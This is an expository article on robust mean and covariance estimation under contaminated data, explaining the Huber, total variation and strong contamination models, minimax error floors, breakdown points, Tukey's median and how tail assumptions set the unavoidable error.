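# The unavoidable error of robust mean and covariance estimation on contaminated data

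## Contaminated data and the error that more samples cannot remove

Robust statistics is the study of how to estimate the properties of a population when part of the data is wrong. The errors may come from a faulty instrument, a copying mistake, or someone who wants the estimate to be wrong. The two most important properties are the mean, or average value, and the covariance, a matrix that records how far the data spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. If an adversary controls a fixed fraction ε of the data, called the contamination fraction, no method can recover either property exactly, even from infinitely many samples.

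With clean data, more samples reduce the error. Suppose that n samples, each a list of d numbers, come independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The obvious estimate of μ is the sample mean, which has an error of about 1/√n in each coordinate. The squared errors add up to about d/n over the d coordinates, so the estimate lies about √(d/n) from μ. This distance, called the sampling error, is about 0.1 for d = 100 with 10,000 samples and 0.01 with a million. No other estimator improves on that rate by more than a constant factor, according to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane.

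Shifting one of n samples by n·M moves their mean by M, so a single bad point can change the sample mean by any amount. The median, the middle value of the sorted data, barely changes. For one-dimensional Gaussian data, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) bounds the median's error by at most order 1/√n + ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated data. With a million samples and ε = 0.05, the first term shrinks to 0.001 but the second remains 0.05. Kamath calls the second term the cost of contamination. How large it must be depends on what the adversary may do to the data.

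### Three models of contamination

Ten measurements from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 might be, in sorted order, −1.5, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. Their mean and median are both 0. Let ε = 0.2, and suppose the adversary wants to push the estimate upwards with bad points at 3, which is extreme but not implausible.

In Huber contamination, the data come from a mixture X = (1−ε)D + εE, where D is the clean distribution and E is any distribution the adversary chooses. With ε = 0.2, each observation is clean with probability 0.8 and comes from E otherwise. The adversary cannot choose which clean points survive. Suppose chance replaces −0.4 and 0.7 with 3s. The mean rises to 0.57 and the median to 0.25. The eight remaining points are still a random sample from D, which is why statisticians describe this adversary as one who only adds points.

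The next model uses total variation distance to measure how far apart two distributions are. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1, because heads has probability 0.5 under one and 0.6 under the other, and no event separates them by more. Suppose both tosses are decided by one random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The fair coin lands heads if u is below 0.5, and the biased coin lands heads if u is below 0.6. Each coin then has the right probability of heads, and they disagree only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which is one toss in ten. Someone who can alter a tenth of the tosses can therefore make a fair coin pass for a 60% coin. Such a joint construction is called a coupling, and University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025)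 proves in general that two distributions can be coupled so that they disagree with probability equal to their distance.

Total variation contamination allows the data to come from any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, so the adversary can now remove probability as well as add it. For the ten measurements, a damaging choice is to move the lowest fifth of the Gaussian, everything below about −0.84, to 3. This changes the measurements −1.5 and −1.0 to 3. The mean becomes 0.85 and the median 0.55, both clearly worse than before with the same number of bad points.

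Even this adversary has to choose a rule before seeing any data, and the rule would have missed the second-lowest measurement if it had been −0.8. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the clean sample first, then replaces up to εn of its points with arbitrary ones. It can therefore always replace the two lowest points, whatever their values. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) also lets the adversary know the true mean and the estimator, so it can place points just inside any fixed cutoff for outliers.

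The three models increase in strength from Huber to total variation to strong contamination. A Huber mixture changes the probability of any event by at most ε, so it is always a case of total variation contamination, but not every case of total variation contamination is a Huber mixture. With ε = 0.1, a Huber adversary can shift a fair coin's apparent rate of heads only to between 0.45 and 0.55, while a total variation adversary can reach 0.4 or 0.6. Strong contamination can reproduce total variation contamination because of the coupling. If two distributions are at distance ε, n samples from one look like n samples from the other with about εn replacements. The number of replacements can slightly exceed εn by chance, but the probability of exceeding it by a given percentage falls exponentially with n.

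Letting the adversary see the sample before corrupting it mostly increases the amount of data needed. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any algorithm that withstands an adversary who commits in advance can be made to withstand the matching adversary who sees the sample first, by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random subset of it. The larger sample is polynomial in the original size (the paper's bound has a fourth power), and some increase is unavoidable for certain tasks. An exception comes from later work, cited in the paper, which constructed a learning task on an infinite domain that can be solved with finitely many samples if the adversary adds points without seeing the sample, but not if the adversary sees it first. For data stored at finite precision, however, a polynomial factor hardly affects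 what unlimited data would allow, so the lower bounds that matter most in this subject are those for the weaker adversaries, who commit in advance.

### Worst-case error, the floor and the breakdown point

An estimator can look good against a clumsy adversary, so theorists judge it by its worst case. For each estimator, take the true mean and the contamination that hurt it most. Then choose the estimator whose worst case is mildest. The result is the minimax error, which in squared form reads

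inf over estimators μ̂, sup over means μ and adversaries, of E‖μ̂ − μ‖².

The error floor is what remains of the minimax error, measured as a distance, when n grows without limit.

The coin example already has an unavoidable error. Let ε = 0.1 under total variation contamination, and suppose that an endless run of tosses shows 60% heads. The coin could be fair, with a tenth of all tosses changed from tails to heads, or it could have a 70% chance of heads, with a tenth changed from heads to tails. More tosses would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which coin produced it. Any single estimate is at least 0.1 away from at least one of 0.5 and 0.7. Reporting the observed frequency achieves an error of at most 0.1 in the limit, so the unavoidable error is exactly ε. Under Huber contamination, the same reasoning gives a lower value of ε/(2(1−ε)), or about 0.056.

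For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and no prior restriction on its mean, Peng and Neykov worked out the minimax squared error under strong contamination for every ε below one half. Up to constant factors, it is the larger of

d / (n(1−2ε)) and ε² · log(e/(1−2ε)).

The left-hand quantity is sampling error with a smaller effective sample. An adversary who controls k points can cancel out k clean ones, which leaves n − 2k to learn from. With 400 bad points in 1,000, the estimator effectively has 200 clean ones. This sampling error still vanishes as n grows. The right-hand quantity depends on neither n nor the dimension d. Its square root is the error that more samples cannot remove, which is of order ε when ε is small.

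As ε approaches one half, the logarithm goes to infinity. At one half, estimation fails altogether, because if half the data come from one population and half from another, there is no way to tell from the data which half is clean. The growth is surprisingly slow, with the square root of the right-hand quantity about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, about 1.1 at ε = 0.49 and only about 1.5 at ε = 0.4999.

The breakdown point, which is easy to confuse with the floor, is the contamination fraction at which error becomes unbounded. Statisticians usually state it for a particular estimator. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it for a finite sample as the smallest share of points whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the sample mean that share is 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows. For the median of the ten measurements it is 5/10, and one half is the maximum for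 any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data when all the points shift together. Below the breakdown point the error is finite but can still be large.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has a breakdown point of one half, the best possible. Yet in d dimensions its error can reach order ε√d if an adversary places all the outliers in the same direction, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. With d = 10,000, that is order 100ε, compared with order ε for the unavoidable error. Peter Huber, after whom the mixture model is named, wrote in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) that uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5%.

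### Why the clean data must be well behaved

Robust estimation requires some assumption about the clean distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example on the real line. Suppose that one value x has probability ε, that every other single value has probability zero, and that x is the mean. Without an adversary, one can find the mean by drawing samples until some value appears twice. But an adversary who can change an ε fraction of the samples can replace every copy of x, either with distinct values so that nothing repeats, or with copies of a false value.

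The average of the rest of the distribution can depend on values so far out and so rare that a sample of any given size will almost certainly miss them, because a tiny probability multiplied by a huge value can still be large. If clean data may contain points at any distance, there is also no principled way to tell whether an extreme value is a corruption or a legitimate part of the population.

The usual remedy is to assume something about the tails, the probabilities of values far from the mean. A Gaussian assumption fixes them completely. A sub-Gaussian distribution has tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. The probability of landing more than t standard deviations from the mean is then at most e^(−t²/2), up to constants. Many non-Gaussian distributions qualify, including any confined to a bounded number of standard deviations from the mean. A weaker assumption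 limits only the variance in each direction, which permits much heavier tails. The farther clean data may lie from the mean, the more easily an adversary can disguise corrupted points as clean ones, and the larger the unavoidable error.

### From Tukey to data poisoning

Early work on robust estimation concerned accidental errors. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey showed that standard procedures could fail badly under slight departures from the Gaussian. He argued that the practical worry was "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since anyone would notice a gross departure. Huber's mixture model followed in 1964. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) dates two stronger versions of that model, with total variation contamination in 1965 and strong contamination in 2016. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown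 point in work from 1968 and 1971.

By then Tukey had proposed a version of the median for many dimensions whose error for Gaussian data has the optimal order √(d/n) + ε, but computing it is NP-hard in general, and the known methods take time exponential in d. The fast alternatives had errors that grew with a power of d, and they could tolerate only a fraction of bad points that shrank as the dimension grew. Two groups improved on these methods in 2016. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala found an efficient estimator whose error grew only like √(log d). Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension entirely, in part with filters that discard points along directions of suspiciously high variance. The journal version of their work is *Robust Estimators in High-Dimensions Without the Computational Intractability* (2019).

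In machine learning, a real adversary may contaminate the data by inserting or altering training points, called poisons, to change what a model learns. Kamath places contamination on a scale from innocent clerical error to malicious poisoning. The contamination models fit poisoning well in the respects that matter for the unavoidable error. Someone who uploads pictures or text to a site that others scrape for training data controls a limited share of the dataset but can choose the content of that share freely, much as in Huber's model. Someone who can edit existing records after reading them is closer to strong contamination. Data sanitization removes suspicious training points before training, but none of the models requires the bad points to look suspicious.

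The match is imperfect in two ways. First, few real attackers know the whole clean dataset and the defender's exact procedure, so a worst-case bound may overstate the threat. Second, a trained model is much more complicated than a mean. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly averages the corrections computed from individual examples, but a bound on the error of one average does not translate directly into a bound on the behaviour of the finished model. The bound does apply directly to estimates of the mean. Removing suspicious points and averaging the rest is itself an estimator, so its worst-case error cannot fall below the bound, whatever rule it uses to remove points.

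## Why the mean of a Gaussian cannot be estimated better than order ε

The coin that showed 60% heads could be a fair coin or a 70% coin, and more tosses would not settle which. The same problem arises with Gaussian data, because two Gaussians with slightly different means overlap so much that an adversary who controls a small share of the data can make their samples indistinguishable. No estimator can then be right in both cases, and the largest gap between the means that the adversary can hide determines the size of the unavoidable error.

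### Two clean distributions behind one dataset

Let P₀ and P₁ be two candidates for the clean distribution, with densities p₀ and p₁. Under Huber contamination, the adversary needs two noise distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, for which

(1−ε)P₀ + εQ₀ = (1−ε)P₁ + εQ₁.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, place the noise where the two densities differ. If the clean data come from P₀, the adversary adds points only where p₁ is higher than p₀, in proportion to the excess p₁ − p₀. If they come from P₁, the roles of p₀ and p₁ are swapped. In both cases the added points make up the difference between the clean density and the higher of the two, so both mixtures have the density (1−ε)·max(p₀, p₁).

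The adversary must have enough noise to fill the gaps between each density and the higher of the two. Let T be the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. The area by which p₁ exceeds p₀ is T, so the area under the higher curve is 1 + T. The higher curve scaled by 1−ε must have area 1 to be a probability density, so (1−ε)(1+T) = 1, or T = ε/(1−ε). If T is smaller, the adversary can put the leftover noise at the same arbitrary points in both cases.

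If T is larger, no choice of noise will work. Suppose the two mixtures were equal. Then for any event A,

(1−ε)(P₀(A) − P₁(A)) = ε(Q₁(A) − Q₀(A)) ≤ ε,

because two probabilities differ by at most 1. Dividing by 1−ε shows that T is at most ε/(1−ε). Two clean distributions can therefore produce the same contaminated data exactly when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε).

For example, with ε = 0.1 the limit is 1/9, which is the distance between a coin with a 4/9 chance of heads and one with a 5/9 chance. Mixing 10% pure heads into tosses of the first gives a 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5 chance of heads. Mixing 10% pure tails into tosses of the second gives 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. Both now look like a fair coin, and half the gap between their original chances of heads is the floor of 0.056 given earlier.

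Now let P₀ and P₁ have means μ₀ and μ₁ at distance Δ from each other. No estimate can be closer than Δ/2 to both means. Datasets of any size n have the same distribution in the two cases, so in at least one case the error is at least Δ/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for randomised estimators and for algorithms with unlimited computing time, even if the statistician knows ε, P₀, P₁ and the adversary's whole construction.

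### The modulus of continuity

Nothing in this argument is special to means. Suppose the clean distribution P_θ depends on some parameter θ, and L(θ₁, θ₂) measures the error of answering θ₁ when the truth is θ₂. The modulus of continuity, a quantity that Chen and his co-authors credit to David Donoho and Richard Liu, is

ω(ε) = sup { L(θ₁, θ₂) : TV(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε) },

where TV is total variation distance. It is the largest change in the parameter that contamination can hide. Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax error under Huber contamination is at least of the order of ω(ε) or of the minimax error with clean data, whichever is larger. Only the error with clean data shrinks as n grows. Finding a lower bound on the floor thus becomes a question about distances between clean distributions, with no need to consider particular estimators or adversaries.

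The modulus is large when a small change in the distribution can change the parameter a lot. For example, the parameter may be the direction in which Gaussian data vary most, where the variance exceeds that in orthogonal directions by λ. The smaller λ is, the less the distribution changes when this direction rotates, and the unavoidable error is of order ε/λ. A small change in the distribution can also move the mean a lot when the clean distribution may have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

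A lower bound of this kind is useful only if some estimator comes close to it. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, supply a test for choosing between P₀ and P₁. Let A be the set of points where p₀ is higher than p₁. The test counts the fraction of the data that fall in A and chooses the candidate whose probability of A is closer to that fraction. If T exceeds 2ε, the two worst-case probabilities of a wrong choice add up to at most

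4·exp(−n(T − 2ε)²/2).

With ε = 0.05, T = 0.2 and 2,000 samples, that is below 0.0002. The standard likelihood ratio test has no such guarantee, because it multiplies the ratios for all the data points, and a single extreme value can outweigh the rest. The counting test gives every point equal weight. It also works without knowing ε, which cannot be determined from the samples because noise can look like clean data.

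Chen and colleagues turn the test into an estimator by comparing every pair of distributions in a finite grid of candidates and selecting the one that wins the most comparisons. With enough data, the selected distribution's total variation distance from the clean distribution is of order ε. Therefore, for any family that such a grid can cover, the smallest achievable error in total variation distance is of order ε. The corresponding error in the mean depends on the family.

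### The floor for a one-dimensional Gaussian

Take two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means Δ apart. Their densities cross halfway between the means, and on each side of the crossing the density with the nearer mean is higher. The event that best separates them is therefore "the point lies below the midpoint". Its probability is Φ(Δ/2) for the Gaussian with the lower mean and 1 − Φ(Δ/2) for the other, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. The total variation distance is the difference between these probabilities,

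T = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

Setting T equal to ε/(1−ε) and solving for Δ/2 gives the floor under Huber contamination:

Δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1−ε))).

At ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the error is Φ⁻¹(0.556), or 0.140. An adversary who controls a tenth of the data can make a Gaussian with mean −0.14 and one with mean 0.14 produce identically distributed samples. For small ε, Φ must rise by about ε/2 from its value of one half at zero, where its slope is the peak Gaussian density, 1/√(2π). Dividing ε/2 by this slope gives a bound of about √(π/2)·ε, or 1.25ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that no algorithm can achieve an error below √(π/2)·ε.

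The noise that causes this confusion looks ordinary. For small ε, its density on one side of the midpoint is close to x·e^(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the midpoint in standard deviations, and it is zero on the other side. The noise points are most common at a distance of 1, their average distance is 1.25, and only about 1% of them lie beyond 3. Outliers at a distance of 30 would move the sample mean much further, but a simple cutoff would remove them.

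The combined data in this example are symmetric about the midpoint between the two candidate means, so the sample mean converges to that midpoint. Its error is 0.14 at ε = 0.1, no worse than that of the best possible estimator. The sample mean fails badly only against other adversaries, such as one who places points at 30.

### The median attains the floor

The median does well against every adversary. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, works out its worst case for clean data with mean 0. The adversary can do no more damage than by placing all the noise on one side, say far to the right. The median then settles at the value b with half the total probability below it. Only clean data lie there, so

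(1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2,

which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))), exactly the floor. The noise can lie just above b or a million standard deviations out without changing the result.

Loh also proves a matching lower bound for estimators that move with the data, so that adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to the estimate. An adversary could turn clean data with mean 0 into a contaminated distribution centred at b, or into the same distribution shifted to −b. The estimates for the two must differ by exactly 2b, so at least one has an error of b or more. Some such condition is needed because a rule that always answers 0 has no error when the true mean is 0. The argument from indistinguishable data drops the condition and instead takes the worst case over all means, where the rule that always answers 0 does badly because the true mean can be far from 0.

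The counting test succeeds up to the same limit for two Gaussians. The set A then contains the points nearer to μ₀ than to μ₁, so the test chooses the mean that is nearer to most of the points. If μ₀ is correct, at least a share (1−ε)Φ(Δ/2) of the points are nearer to it, even if every contaminated point is nearer to μ₁. This share exceeds one half exactly when Δ/2 exceeds the floor.

Total variation contamination raises the floor because the adversary can remove clean probability as well as add noise. Two distributions can now yield the same data if their distance is at most 2ε. The average (P₀ + P₁)/2 lies at distance T/2 from each, so the adversary can turn either into it when T is at most 2ε. If T is larger, no distribution lies within ε of both. Setting 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 equal to 2ε gives a floor of

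Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε),

which is 0.253 at ε = 0.1 and close to 2.5ε when ε is small. The median attains this floor too. In the worst case, the adversary takes probability ε from the far left and moves it to the far right, so the median lands where Φ(b) − ε = 1/2. A bound by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, gives the same value in one dimension. The large-sample limit is no different under strong contamination, where the adversary moves the lowest εn sample points to the top.

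| Contamination fraction ε | Floor, Huber contamination | Floor, total variation or strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| 0.2 | 0.319 | 0.524 |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.842 |
| 0.4 | 0.967 | 1.282 |
| 0.49 | 2.062 | 2.326 |

These values are in standard deviations of the clean data. If adult heights had a standard deviation of 7 cm, an adversary who controls a tenth of the records could hide an error of about 1 cm in the average by adding records, or about 1.8 cm by replacing them.

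### More dimensions barely raise the floor

In d dimensions, let the clean data be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Two such Gaussians whose means are a distance Δ apart differ only along the line joining their means, so their total variation distance is still 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. The unavoidable error is therefore at least as large as in one dimension, but it could in principle be larger.

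Geometry limits how far the error floor can rise in higher dimensions. With unlimited data, a statistician could learn the contaminated distribution exactly and list every mean that could have produced it. No two of these means are more than Δ apart, where Δ is twice the one-dimensional floor. On a line, the midpoint of the list is within Δ/2 of every candidate. In a plane, three candidates might form a triangle with sides of length Δ, whose centre is 0.58Δ from each corner. Jung's theorem guarantees that in any number of dimensions, a ball of radius Δ/√2 contains the whole list. Using the ball's centre as the estimate keeps the error within √2 times the one-dimensional floor, so the error is at most 0.198 when ε = 0.1.

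For small ε this limit is √π·ε, or about 1.77ε. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives an algorithm whose error approaches that value, but its running time grows exponentially with the dimension of the subspace in which it searches for the mean.

### Tukey's median

John Tukey's generalisation of the median reaches order ε with a simpler definition. Choose a point θ and pass a flat cut through it: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. Count the share of the data on one side, including any points on the cut. The Tukey depth of θ is the smallest share that any such cut can leave on one side. In symbols, for data X₁, …, Xₙ,

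depth(θ) = min over unit vectors u of (1/n) · #{i : u·Xᵢ ≤ u·θ}.

A point at the edge of the data has depth near zero, because some hyperplane through it has almost no data on one side. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

The error bound follows from how depth changes with distance. For clean Gaussian data, a point at distance r from the mean has depth 1 − Φ(r), which is 0.5 at the mean, 0.46 at r = 0.1 and 0.16 at r = 1. Under Huber contamination with unlimited data, the true mean keeps a depth of at least (1−ε)/2, because the clean points alone supply that much on every side. The deepest point must do at least as well. Noise can account for at most ε of its depth, so its depth among the clean data is at least 1/2 − ε/(1−ε). Its distance r from the true mean must then satisfy

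Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1−ε).

In any dimension, this guarantees an error of at most 0.28 at ε = 0.1 and at most about 2.5ε for small ε, which is twice the one-dimensional lower bound.

It does appear in the sampling error. With finite data, the share of clean points on one side of a cut differs from its true probability, and the argument needs this difference to be small for every possible cut at once. Its largest value is of order √(d/n). Chen and colleagues prove that, for ε below 1/5, the squared error of Tukey's median is with high probability at most of order

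max(d/n, ε²).

They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The two quantities are equal when n = d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is a million samples, and collecting more improves the estimate little. With fewer samples, the contamination is too small to affect the rate. Tukey's median can therefore tolerate about √(nd) bad points, 10,000 in this example, and still match the rate for clean data.

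The Tukey median is weak at high contamination. Its error bound for Gaussians under total variation contamination is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε), which becomes infinite at ε = 1/4. Zhu and colleagues show that its breakdown point is 1/4 in three or more dimensions if the clean distribution may be any distribution that looks symmetric about the same centre from every direction. In their example, the clean distribution puts probability 1/4 on each corner of a flat square, and the adversary lifts one corner far above the others to form a tall tetrahedron. Any plane through an interior point has at least one corner on each side, so every interior point has the maximum depth, 1/4. The estimate can therefore lie anywhere inside, including near the distant tip. If the adversary can only add points, the breakdown point is 1/3. Another estimator in the same paper selects the symmetric distribution whose halfspace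 probabilities best match the data's, and it reaches the maximum breakdown point of 1/2.

A bigger practical obstacle is that finding Tukey's median is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly for every set of points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more direct way to get error of order ε. Their method takes the ordinary median of the data along each of about 2^d directions, up to a constant in the exponent, and then finds a point consistent with all these medians. That is about a million directions at d = 20 and far more than any computer could handle at d = 100. However, the NP-hardness result concerns exact answers for arbitrary sets of points, so it does not rule out a fast estimator with error of order ε for contaminated Gaussian data.

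Real data rarely have the same spread in every direction. Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians*, construct an estimator for Gaussians with any covariance, under strong contamination. Its unavoidable error is of order ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction. Its sampling error depends on the effective rank instead of the dimension. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one of 1,000 coordinates has variance 1 and each of the others has variance 0.001, the effective rank is about 2, so the sampling error is close to what it would be in two dimensions. This estimator also takes time exponential in d.

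### Why the coordinate-wise median loses a factor of √d

When the data are contaminated, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error √d times the unavoidable minimum, which is of order ε. This can happen even though the method is fast, has a high breakdown point, and achieves the optimal error of order √(d/n) on clean data.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error of the coordinatewise median grows with the dimension d. They put the true mean at the origin and all the contaminated points at (1, 1, …, 1). In every coordinate, a share ε of the data then sits at 1, to the right of the median, and shifts the median by the full one-dimensional amount, which is 0.14 at ε = 0.1. By the Pythagorean theorem, the total error is 0.14·√d, or 1.4 for d = 100 and 14 for d = 10,000. In general, the squared error with n samples is of order d·max(1/n, ε²).

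The same bad points shift every coordinate at once, so a fixed share of noise can cause d times the squared error it would cause in one coordinate. This also makes the bad points stand out along the diagonal direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d. The clean data still have standard deviation 1 in that direction, but the noise sits at √d, which is 10 standard deviations out when d = 100. The median along the diagonal would be wrong by only 0.14. Tukey's median uses every direction, including the diagonal, which a method that takes each coordinate separately never uses.

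The difference matters even when contamination is rare. The coordinate-wise median achieves the same error rate as on clean data only if there are at most about √n bad points, whereas the limit for Tukey's median is about √(nd). With a million samples in 100 dimensions, these limits are about 1,000 and 10,000 bad points.

### Contamination close to one half

Most results of this kind assume that ε stays a fixed distance below one half. The October 2026 paper by Peng and Neykov covers every ε below one half under strong contamination. The minimax squared error is then, up to constants, the larger of d/(n(1−2ε)) and ε²·log(e/(1−2ε)).

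The effective sample size is n(1−2ε) because the adversary can cancel out clean points. With two candidate means, an adversary controlling k = εn of the n samples can replace them with fresh draws around whichever candidate is not the true mean. The dataset then contains k draws around each candidate, which don't help to choose between them, plus n − 2k more around the true mean. Peng and Neykov extend the idea to any finite set of candidates and show that an adversary can always keep the average squared error at or above half of what the best estimator would achieve with n − 2k clean samples.

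The logarithm comes from the Gaussian tail. The exact one-dimensional floor, Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), is the point that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability (1−2ε)/2. The probability of exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the floor is near √(2·log(1/(1−2ε))) when ε is close to one half. The exact floor is 2.33 at ε = 0.49 and 3.72 at ε = 0.4999. Peng and Neykov's result determines the rate but not the constant. In one dimension, the exact floor is about two to three times the square root of their expression for every ε.

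The lower bound needs one adjustment for finite samples. Turning samples from one Gaussian into samples from another takes a random number of replacements, which varies by order √n and could exceed the number the adversary is allowed. Peng and Neykov therefore choose two means whose distributions are closer than 2ε by a margin of order 1/√n. For the upper bound, they run a tournament among candidate means, moving from a coarse grid to finer ones. In each comparison, the candidate nearer to the majority of the data points wins. The number of candidates grows exponentially with d, so this too shows what error is achievable without giving a practical algorithm.

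Knowing something about the mean in advance can reduce the sampling error but not the minimum error caused by contamination. Suppose that at most s of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero, with s much smaller than d. The factor d in the sampling term falls to about s·log(ed/s). With d = 10,000 and s = 10, it falls from 10,000 to about 80. The term ε²·log(e/(1−2ε)) stays the same, because the adversary can hide a shift of the same size in a single coordinate.

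## How the tails of the clean data set the size of the floor

A statistician who knows that the clean data are exactly Gaussian can keep the error from contamination to order ε. Weaker assumptions about the tails allow more candidates for the clean distribution, including some that differ only in the tails. A few points there can shift the mean a lot while barely changing the distribution, so the adversary can cause a larger error without being detected.

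### Hiding a shift in the tails

Suppose the statistician knows only that the clean data have variance at most 1, and let the contamination fraction ε be 0.01. An infinite sample has 98% of its points at 0, 1% at 10 and 1% at −10. Under Huber contamination, the clean data could be the points at 0 and 10, with the adversary having added those at −10. The clean data would then have mean 0.101 and variance 1. The clean data could also be the points at 0 and −10, with mean −0.101. The sample is the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.101 in one of them. If the clean data were known to be Gaussian, the corresponding minimum error would be 0.013.

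The hidden shift is roughly ε times M, where M is the farthest distance from the mean at which a share ε of the clean points may lie. Each assumption about the tails sets its own limit on M:

- If the variance is at most 1, a share ε at distance M contributes about εM² to it, so M can be at most about 1/√ε. The shift is of order √ε.
- If the k-th moment, the average of |X − μ|^k, is at most 1, then εM^k can be at most about 1. This allows M = ε^(−1/k) and a shift of order ε^(1−1/k).
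- For sub-Gaussian data, setting the tail bound e^(−M²/2) equal to ε gives M = √(2·log(1/ε)), so the shift is of order ε√log(1/ε). The points at 0 can be replaced by a Gaussian bulk, with the two clusters at about 3 and −3 when ε = 0.01.

Diakonikolas and Kane give the first and last of these lower bounds. The last holds even if the statistician also knows that the variance is 1 in every direction.

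Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, express all three floors in one formula. They describe the tails by an increasing function ψ and require the average of ψ(|X − μ|/σ) to be at most 1 in every direction. Choosing ψ(x) = x² limits the variance, x^k limits the k-th moment, and e^(x²) − 1 makes the distribution sub-Gaussian. For ε below 0.499, the floor is, up to constant factors,

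σ · ε · ψ⁻¹(1/(2ε)).

This is again a mass multiplied by a distance, since ψ⁻¹(1/(2ε)) is about as far out as a share of order ε can lie.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of M | Order of the floor | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | 1/√ε | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | ε^(−1/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Sub-Gaussian | √log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
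| Exactly Gaussian | shape fixed | ε | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

The first three rows omit constant factors, while the Gaussian row gives the exact one-dimensional floor under Huber contamination. The fourth-moment row uses the fourth root of the moment bound as its unit rather than the standard deviation.

At 1% contamination, assuming the clean data are sub-Gaussian gives a floor only a little lower than assuming a bounded fourth moment. The k-th root of a sub-Gaussian distribution's k-th moment grows no faster than √k, so the floor is at most of order √k · ε^(1−1/k) for every k. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, set k = log(1/ε), which gives a bound of order ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01 this k is only 4.6, close to the 4 of the fourth-moment bound. Lighter tails matter more when contamination is rarer, and at ε = 0.0001 the two floors differ by a factor of three.

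When k = 1, the only assumption is a bound on the average distance from the mean, and the floor does not shrink with ε, because a share ε of the data at a distance of order 1/ε shifts the mean by the same amount however small ε is. At the opposite extreme, clean data that always lie within a fixed distance of their mean have a floor of order ε, even if they are asymmetric.

An adversary who can alter clean points can also exploit the tails by pulling every point above a high quantile down to that quantile, an attack Lugosi and Mendelson consider. The altered data look like a clean sample from a distribution that ends at that quantile. If the clean data take the value 0 with probability 1 − ε and ±1/√ε with probability ε/2 each, pulling the upper tail down to 0 lowers the mean by √ε/2. The attack has little effect on Gaussian data, where pulling in the top 0.5% lowers the mean by 0.0016, compared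 with a floor of 0.025 for an adversary who can replace 1% of the points.

Because this attack alters clean points, Lugosi and Mendelson left open whether sub-Gaussian data might have a floor of only order ε under Huber contamination. The two clusters only require the adversary to add points, so the floor is of order ε√log(1/ε) under Huber contamination too.

### Resilience

Proving that the adversary can do no worse requires a limit on how far apart two means can be when their distributions are close. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) base such a limit on one property of the clean data, its resilience at level ε, which is the most that deleting an ε-fraction of a distribution's mass can move its mean. If this value is small, no small group of points has much influence on the mean.

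Deleting an ε-fraction of the points moves the mean the most when they are the farthest points in one direction. Resilience at level ε therefore equals ε/(1−ε) times the average distance of those points from the mean, measured along the worst direction. For a standard Gaussian, the top 1% of points lie 2.67 above the mean on average, so deleting them moves the mean by 0.027.

Two candidate distributions at total variation distance T have a fraction 1 − T of their mass in common, and deleting a fraction T from either one leaves exactly this common part. If ρ is the larger of their resiliences at level T, both means lie within ρ of the mean of the common part, so they lie within 2ρ of each other. Zhu and colleagues use this argument to bound the modulus of continuity, the largest change in the mean that can go undetected under contamination.

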